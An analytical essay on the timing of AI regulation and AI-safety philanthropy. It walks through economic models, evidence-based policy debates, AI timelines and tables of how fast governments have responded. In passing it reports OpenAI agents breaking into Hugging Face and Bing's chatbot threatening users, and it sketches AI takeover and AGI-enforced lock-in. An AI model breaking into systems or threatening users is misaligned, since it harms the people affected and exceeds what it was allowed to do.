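Acting now is the best course if the legislature can repeal the rule. In period one, acting costs 10 and waiting costs 15 on average. After that, the two courses are identical, because an early rule that is easy to repeal leaves the later choice open just as waiting does. The result depends on the probability of harm. If it were only 0.1, waiting would cost 6 in total and acting 11. With these costs, the two are equal at a probability of 0.2, where the expected damage in period one equals the cost of the rule.

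If repeal were impossible, acting would lead to a loss of 20, and waiting would be slightly better. The power to repeal is therefore worth 7, and Rinehart's argument is strongest against rules that would be hard to remove. Harm can also be irreversible, which is the situation Arrow and Fisher worried about. If a harmful technology, once released, caused damage in both periods whatever the legislature did later, waiting would lead to a loss of 30.

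If the legislature starts work only once the truth is known and needs a whole period to finish, the rule takes effect after all the damage is done. The loss from waiting is then 30, the same as from never regulating. Anyone who recommends waiting is therefore also assuming that the government will be able to act quickly later.

Acting early is less worthwhile when the rule fits the technology poorly. A rule written before people understand the technology may target the wrong systems or require the wrong precautions. If it stops only half the damage in period one, the total loss from acting is 20.5, which is 2.5 more than from waiting, even if the legislature fixes the rule immediately afterward.

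The early rule does worse if the legislature also needs a full period to correct or repeal a rule, just as it does to pass one. An early rule that stops half the damage then costs 17.5 in each period, or 35 in total, which is worse than waiting and getting a rule too late. Under these conditions, an early rule beats waiting only if it stops more than two thirds of the damage. A slow legislature is therefore a reason to start early only when the first draft is reasonably good. Which row of the table a real AI bill resembles depends on how long governments take and how well early rules have fitted, and there is evidence on both.

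### How fast should a risky technology spread?

In the example, society adopts the technology fully or not at all, and it learns the truth at a set time. Economists have built models that drop one or both simplifications. "Waiting" in these models means holding back the technology, while Rinehart uses it to mean holding back the law. A finding that society should adopt AI slowly is therefore usually an argument for some rule, since companies would move faster without one.

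In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

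Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster, at a rate of λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. A sector should switch when its extra output today exceeds its expected loss, which is μλ times the probability of getting stuck times everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. Sectors where misuse would do little damage switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

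In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have switched get stuck, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

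A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, faster improvement also makes a future disaster worse. Second, most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

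Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be the last. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore would solve the problem, but a government would need very detailed information to set it. A cruder policy lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bans the technology in high-damage sectors until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving companies alone, as long as society bears more of the damage than they do.

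The long delays depend on the strong assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognize many possible misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use.

### What if people learn only by using it?

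*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) replaces the assumption that learning about harms needs only time. Gans calls that kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, the more widely people use a harmful technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

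Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and weigh both periods equally. A planner who could never learn whether it is harmful would adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. If full use in period one reveals the answer, and the planner can withdraw the technology afterward, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 40 percent. At 40 percent, the planner expects to lose 0.6 in period one while learning whether the technology is harmful, and to gain 0.6 in period two from the 60 percent chance that it is safe.

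If nobody can withdraw the technology, the same numbers lead to different choices. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent would otherwise adopt fully, but should now adopt at only two thirds of the full level in period one. A planner who puts it at 27 percent would otherwise refuse, but should now adopt at about 45 percent of the full level in order to learn. Irreversibility makes the more optimistic planner more careful, but it doesn't always justify refusing to adopt. With lab learning, by contrast, a planner never has a reason to adopt early to gain information.

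The earlier two-period example changes in the same way. If a rule that stops all the damage also prevents anyone from discovering whether there was any danger, the legislature will keep the rule in period two without knowing whether it is needed. Acting now then costs 20 instead of 13, so waiting, which costs 18, is better. This is probably the best argument for patience in the economic literature, and it applies to rules that keep a technology off the market but not to rules that require companies to report accidents.

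Whether to learn from laboratory tests or from use depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after release, but less well when people change their behavior in response to a product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once millions of people use it. But Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have some precedent, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by doing is much less attractive when the question is whether a system will escape human control, because a society that found out through use might not get a chance to act on what it learned.

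Gans also considers spending on protection, such as better cybersecurity, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor too. Protection makes early use less dangerous, but it makes the information from early use less valuable, because less damage is left to avoid. A society with good defenses therefore has less need to release a product early just to learn what goes wrong.

Supervised testing is a step between the laboratory and the open market. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a controlled trial, called a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. Taxes on expected harm do worse than this approach in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of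 them believes.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much about it as the regulator does, but is biased toward expansion, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator can't see what the company has learned or exactly how biased it is, so it looks for the rule with the best expected result for society in the worst case.

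The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology at each date and revises the cap as it learns more. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Below the cap, the company can do what it likes and pays no tax.

The proof has two parts. First, the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan. No rule can therefore guarantee more than that. Second, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. A company stays below the cap only if it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the chance to stop later. Since the company is more eager to expand than society is, any reason good enough to hold it back is good enough for society too.

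They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, there is no other rule with this guarantee that the regulator will want to stick to at every later point. This matters because, if a regulator might relent, a company can gain by rushing ahead or stalling to influence the next decision.

The proof doesn't determine where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. They thought the world might still be some distance from needing any policy action. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their model would have the regulator revise the cap after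 such an event, so the break-in doesn't refute it, but it shows how quickly a real regulator might have to make that revision.

Waiting can bring protection as well as knowledge if safety researchers use the time well. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result still holds when the technology can become safer over time. But Li Gan, whose model of racing labs also gave safety research a large role, warns that nobody has measured how productive such research is. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a regulator has to write its rules before it finds out. A strict limit on danger causes little delay if the research is productive, but could cause years of delay if it is weak. Nick Bostrom has modeled the related problem of when a pause would do the most good.

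None of these models includes a legislature that takes two years to agree or a competitor in another country. They support a gradual approach to technologies whose harms would be large and hard to reverse, and they give a reason to let people use other technologies and learn from them. But they can't be used to determine which kind of technology a particular AI system is.

### Does waiting bring the evidence?

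Rinehart's argument depends on regulators learning something while they wait. In the two-period example, the legislature learns the truth after period one at no expense. If it learned nothing, the expected loss from waiting would be 25, made up of 15 in damage during period one and 10 for a rule that it might not need. The information is worth 7, and without it, waiting is much worse than acting now, even when repeal is impossible.

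More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarizes the argument that policymakers can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it is risky too. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough.

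In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues, including Narayanan and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy," the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-assisted cyberattack is could still agree in advance on what to do if one happened.

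On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California-only approach might be warranted, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

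Much of Newsom's veto message is about which systems the bill covered, although people often cite the veto as a decision to wait for proof. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

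Newsom also sought some of the missing evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Li and other experts on a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. It also warns that policymakers' early choices can shape a technology's path for a long time, as they did with the internet. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law that relies mostly on transparency. Waiting did lead to a new law in this case, partly because the governor had asked experts to study the question.

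Many of the same researchers proposed a more active role for governments in 2025. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that policymakers should look for ways to get evidence sooner where experts disagree about a risk. The 2024 statement had already suggested a registry of capable models and a system for reporting harm, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

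### Tobacco and the problem of biased evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the evidence governments are waiting for is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hateful statements and check that it has stopped, but the model may still associate groups of people with different traits in subtler ways. Past evidence is also a poor guide to failures that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes had made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

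Casper and colleagues' most pointed comparison is with tobacco. Cigarette companies spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation, and opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change later made the same argument. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess which come from the AI debate. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticized SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

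The comparison shows that people can ask for evidence in bad faith, but similar wording doesn't prove that they are doing so now. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so a witness who asked for more proof in 1965 was dismissing substantial evidence. No comparable evidence exists yet for an AI catastrophe. The tobacco comparison fits better where AI harms are already well documented, as with deepfakes. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as part of one camp. But they complain that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including a Meta vice president and several company founders, had industry ties that it didn't disclose. The statement was later updated to note that some signatories had other affiliations, without naming them.

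*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines the evidence that reaches the US government through public comments. It uses language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

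Tran and colleagues conclude that this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. That is fair for business as a whole, but they didn't check whether the companies making those calls were the ones citing little. A count of citations also doesn't measure their quality, and a company might describe its own experience without citing anything. Despite a common suspicion, the study found little sign that businesses were using public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite their own research, but when they did, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

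### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition labeling requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. This is their argument for evidence-seeking policy, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support.

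They list 15 goals for such a policy. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would have to register frontier models, document what the models are for and how they should behave, and have the risks assessed both internally and by outsiders. Developers would also write plans for reducing those risks, monitor their models after release, and document their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. The authorities would see these documents in full, while the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents promptly.

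A legal duty to record dangers changes what companies know about themselves. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit. Without a duty to keep records, a careful company can therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked for dangers.

When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15 goals. The United States had only a government institute in place. No jurisdiction allowed courts to compare developers' documents.

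Newsom's complaint about size thresholds is also much weaker when applied to a registration requirement. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, so a ban based on it could block the wrong models, but registering a harmless model by mistake only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as a stopgap until governments can evaluate risks directly.

Some companies will answer that even these requirements are a burden, or that they will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that legislators would pass stricter laws only if the evidence persuaded them, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The first reply is weaker than the second because some requirements are much more burdensome than others. Reporting an accident takes little effort,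 but an outside assessment of a frontier model can take skilled people a long time and requires access to commercial secrets. Both count as "process" requirements, so a legislature still has to weigh the goals one at a time.

People who otherwise disagree about timing support the idea. Even Rinehart, who was arguing against new state bills, writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. In the two-period example, suppose that nobody will learn the truth unless developers have to report what they find, and that this duty costs 1. Waiting then costs 19 with the duty and 25 without it. But this gain depends on a legislature that can act on the reports in time. If the rule still arrives a period late, the damage is 30 regardless of what developers report, and the reporting duty adds 1 to that.

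## Is effort worth more now or later?

Legislatures and donors may both learn something by waiting, but donors have an extra reason to wait because their money can earn interest in the meantime. Researchers and political movements face a similar choice, because time they spend on training or recruiting now can make them more effective in ten years.

### The case for saving

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) considers donors who fund the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future relative to the present. In the simplest version, the impatient donors provide all the funding at first, and the patient donors later take over entirely. Because impatient donors already cover today's needs, a patient donor can add more by saving for years that nobody else is saving for.

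In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill used Trammell's framework to argue that altruists should generally invest their resources instead of trying to do good immediately. The good a donor can expect to do at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly returns diminish as spending rises, and how good the opportunities are. MacAskill calls the last factor "influentialness," and it depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history was not influential in this sense if they had no way of knowing it.

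Suppose a foundation has $10 million for work on AI governance and earns a real return of 5 percent a year. If it saves the money, it will have about $26.5 million in 20 years, or 2.65 times as much. Saving is therefore better if a dollar spent then does more than about 38 percent (1/2.65) as much good as a dollar spent now. Over 200 years, the same return would multiply the money by about 17,000.

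Money can lose its value to the cause in other ways, though. Trustees may drift from the founder's purpose, or a government may seize the fund. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* adds that, before the money is spent, humanity might destroy itself or become so rich that gifts make little difference. Even a small yearly risk adds up over 20 years.

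| Yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose | Expected value of $1 after 20 years | How useful a later dollar must be, compared with one today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.65 | 38% |
| 1% | $2.17 | 46% |
| 2% | $1.77 | 56% |
| 5% | $0.95 | 105% |

At a risk of about 4.8 percent a year, the expected losses cancel the interest. Above that, saving makes sense only if later opportunities are better than today's.

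MacAskill expects later opportunities to do good to be better, mainly because people will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If a donor today has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right project and a later donor would have an 80 percent chance, passing the money on raises its expected value by a third, even before interest. But better knowledge can't help with a choice that other people have already made, so this argument holds only while the important choices remain open.

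Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has tried the idea by starting a fund with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes it as an "emergency fund" for humanity's long-term future that will invest contributions until exceptional opportunities appear.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises the objection that the recipients could do the saving. If a donor gave poor people $10 billion and they invested it at 7 percent, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century, the same amount as if the donor had invested it for them. In AI policy, a donor could similarly give an advocacy group an endowment and let its staff choose when to spend it. A patient donor would keep the money only if they feared the recipients would spend it too soon.

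### What would make the present special?

People who want to spend now often say that humanity is living at the "hinge of history," a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit. MacAskill tests a demanding version of the claim, that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a clinical trial that barely reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about 3.

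MacAskill also thinks people should be suspicious of reasoning that puts them at the most important moment in history, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. They should be especially suspicious because current events are so much more vivid than future ones.

But a donor can't send money to most of those 100 trillion people. MacAskill accepts that comparing the present with perhaps the next thousand years is more practical, and still thinks the present is unlikely to be the most influential time. The shorter span makes the argument for saving much weaker. If each 20-year period in the next thousand years were equally likely to be the most influential, this one would start with a 2 percent chance. Solid evidence about AI could plausibly raise that to even odds, though it would have to be about 50 times more likely if this period is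 the most influential than if it isn't.

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, examined six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, and proposed another based on decision theory. They asked whether each definition puts human agency at the center, helps people make decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria.

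People often confuse several claims about the importance of the present. One is that the risk of extinction is unusually high now. That matters to a donor only if someone can reduce the risk, and the risk may be even higher later. A second claim is that events today will settle the distant future, which could be true even if nobody could predict how. Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, so a donor could agree with it and still save for a hundred years. To justify spending now, a donor needs to show that money can do an unusual amount of good in the next few years, a narrower claim that MacAskill calls influentialness.

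### Evidence about this decade

By February 2025, MacAskill had become much more open to that claim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that since 2017 he had informally compared two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that the present is ordinary and that broad historical trends will continue. The other is to look at what is driving events, such as the exponential growth of coronavirus cases in early 2020. MacAskill thought the second had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a formal record, and without one it is hard to know how many failed predictions he forgot. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his views on AI.

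His other reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. But fast progress alone doesn't make spending more effective. MacAskill had noted in 2020 that rapid change also ruins long-term plans.

Lock-in would make this decade more influential than later ones. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government or company that dominated the world could make its values last. It would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, to enforce a constitution. It would put this AGI in charge of police and military robots and store copies of its weights in several places. It could reload the original copy from time to time to check that newer versions hadn't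 drifted. Dictators have always died eventually, and their successors have often wanted something else, but this system would keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

The regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. If leaders could hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, they would reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the means to stay in power indefinitely.

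MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgment and depends on both AGI and explosive technological progress arriving fairly soon. A natural objection is that political systems have always been in flux. MacAskill replies that past flux doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot.

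If he is even partly right, saving carries a risk that the earlier table leaves out. A fund could survive intact and still be too late to prevent a dictatorship. But the same argument is a reason to be careful with early action. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future by writing liberal values into the Constitution, and a badly chosen rule could last just as long.

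### What can people leave to later AI?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI, even if a donor hopes it will solve them more cheaply. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves AI, and with it the rest of technology. They consider the possibility of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

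Institutions wouldn't speed up to match. In his 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagined the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. Companies might use AI advisers to keep up, but he expects governments to adopt them more slowly because of procurement rules, data privacy and doubts about whether it is legitimate to hand decisions to a machine.

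MacAskill does think people can leave many problems to later AI. The best candidates are in fields where researchers can make progress without new experiments or fieldwork, such as mathematics, philosophy and much of social science. AI can't compress a 70-year study of diet into a week, and it can't give a new organization a ten-year record of keeping its promises. People also need some way to tell whether an AI is trustworthy before they rely on it to make AI trustworthy. Work on how to tell, and on who should control the first very powerful systems, loses most of its value if it comes afterward.

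### Planning without a date

How much time remains is extremely uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave the same median in an August interview with Robert Wiblin, but couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within the next nine months. Anthropic warned investors in November that dramatic acceleration might be imminent, which is a reason to give the early years more weight.

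Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance of a volcanic eruption next year because it probably won't happen. He also warns against waiting until the date becomes clear, since by then only crude emergency measures may be left. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field or training students.

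Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much influence. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book would therefore keep roughly 80 percent of the value it would have without that possibility. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for transformative AI.

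By the same estimate, a donor gains almost nothing by waiting five years to give. A dollar invested at 5 percent grows to $1.28 in that time. If money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, the $1.28 has a four-in-five chance of still being useful, so its expected value is $1.02. The donor therefore has to decide on other grounds, such as whether good projects are short of money now.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a toy model in which the best spending plan depends heavily on when AGI is expected. If the median estimate is ten years away, a donor should spend 5 percent of the money a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is 100 years away, the donor should spend nothing for the first 50 years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* favors spending more now, but in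 its model effort should peak after the single likeliest year for AGI. One commenter found this so odd that it might discredit the model, but AGI can still be more likely to arrive after that year than before it. For example, Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, in which 2028 is the likeliest year for AI to match top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the chance that it will have happened by then is only 27 percent.

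### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, treats transformative AI as a deadline for donors and tries to spread gifts evenly over the unknown number of years before it. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue instead that large donors should do most of their spending during the intelligence explosion. AI investments might return 10 to 100 times the original sum, and AI workers could remove the shortage of good staff that keeps charities from growing quickly. MacAskill previously favored saving because he thought the most important time was probably centuries away, but he now favors it because that time may be only a few years away.

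Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent. It has a stake in the answer because it would like donors to give through its platform, but its main objection is a good one. Many future donors already hold shares in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so their wealth will grow along with any AI investment the patient donor makes.

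In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of the field's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors will be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion will be 1 percent of the total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of the funding, giving now does 50 times as much good. This assumption is a reasonable approximation if each doubling of the field's budget achieves about the same amount, but it understates the value of waiting if AI workers create many new things worth funding.

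In Trammell's model, a patient donor saves because others are already providing for the present. In AI safety, a great deal of money seems likely to arrive later, so by the same reasoning a donor can add the most by giving now. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gifts from people influenced by effective altruism.

MacAskill himself worries that the plan might fail if philanthropists can learn to spend huge sums well only through years of experience, which AI labor can't shorten. He also thinks donors should fund the good opportunities that already exist, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year, and that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, because someone giving $10,000 won't use up those opportunities.

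### Advocacy now, or research and training first?

Among people who do spend now, the dispute about timing often becomes one about what to fund. Some want to put most new money into advocacy (lobbying, public campaigns and work with legislators' staff). Others would rather pay for research and training first, because it is unclear which policies would help and few experts on AI risk have political experience. They also fear that a failed campaign will make the next one harder. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for instance, could have led legislators elsewhere to conclude that the case for AI safety laws was weak.

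Supporters of advocacy answer that some measures, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, are worth having under most views of AI. They think waiting won't prevent opposition, because the largest companies have enough lobbyists to notice a serious bill whenever it appears. They also argue that people learn politics mostly by practicing it, so another five years of policy papers would add very little to a movement's political skill. Critics respond that the number of industry lobbyists overstates the opposition, since many work for several clients and spend most of their time on other subjects.

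*We need unhobbled donors* adds that organizations ideally have years to earn the trust of policymakers and journalists, and that those who arrive early can influence what the movement asks for and whether AI safety stays nonpartisan. It concludes that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late. That is too optimistic about early campaigns, which can tie a movement to one party or to a badly designed rule. The two-period example in the previous section showed that such a rule can make acting early worse than waiting.

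Neither side can be right in general. Suppose a perfectly designed law would prevent 100 units of harm, but the current draft would prevent only half of that and has a 10 percent chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 5 units. Advocates who raise the chance to 20 percent double the benefit, and so do researchers who perfect the draft. A donor should pay for whichever improvement is cheaper. When nobody has a decent draft, research is probably cheaper. Congress now has several bills to choose from, so in the United States the next dollar may well do more good if spent on advocacy, particularly if it helps legislators choose the better bills.

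Advocacy is also slower than this dispute implies. Ord lists building a movement alongside founding a research field as a long-term project. A campaign that needs five years to win its first major law faces the same one-in-five risk of being too late as a book does. Even someone happy to wait until 2031 for a good law therefore has reason to fund the campaign now. Elections also have fixed dates, and a donor who is still saving in 2029 will have missed the chance to influence who governs after 2028.

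Research and training have had some impressive successes. MacAskill attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them frustratingly speculative, but he now thinks the book was enormously influential. Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Both stories come from people close to the projects, and people don't tell such stories about fields that failed to grow. Still, a government that wants experienced advisers in 2030 will need people who start learning the work now.

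AI may change which kinds of work are worth funding early. If MacAskill is right about armchair work, policy papers are among the easier things to leave to later AI systems, unless legislators need them before a vote. A young official's experience and a senator's trust in an advocate take years to build, so a donor with limited money has more reason to fund those early.

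## How fast have governments responded to AI?

In the two-period example of a legislature deciding when to regulate, waiting led to a loss of 18 if the rule took effect as soon as everyone learned the truth, but 30 if it took effect one period later. Governments' record in the four years since the release of ChatGPT is evidence of how fast they can act.

A government's response to AI begins with a trigger, such as an accident or a new capability. The government then takes a first official step, adopts a binding text, brings it into force and finally enforces it. Measuring only the total time doesn't show which of these stages was slow.

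| Rule | Trigger | First official act | Binding text | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Draft, April 2023 | May 2023 | August 15, 2023 | First approvals of public chatbots, August 2023 |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | No single event | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | First public accusation, February 2026 |
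| New York's RAISE Act | No single event | Introduction of the bill, March 2025 | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Can't begin before 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No single event | Senate vote on the AI text, May 21, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 for annual filings; January 1, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Can't begin before 2027 |
| US federal rules for frontier models | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Order on voluntary review, June 2, 2026 | None | None | None |

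The choice of starting point can change a government's response time by years. Measured from ChatGPT's release, as China's response is, California's took 37 months and New York's will have taken 49. Measured from each state's first bill, the totals are 23 and 22 months. The second measure is a better guide to how long lawmaking takes, but it excludes the time before anyone wrote a bill.

### China and three American states

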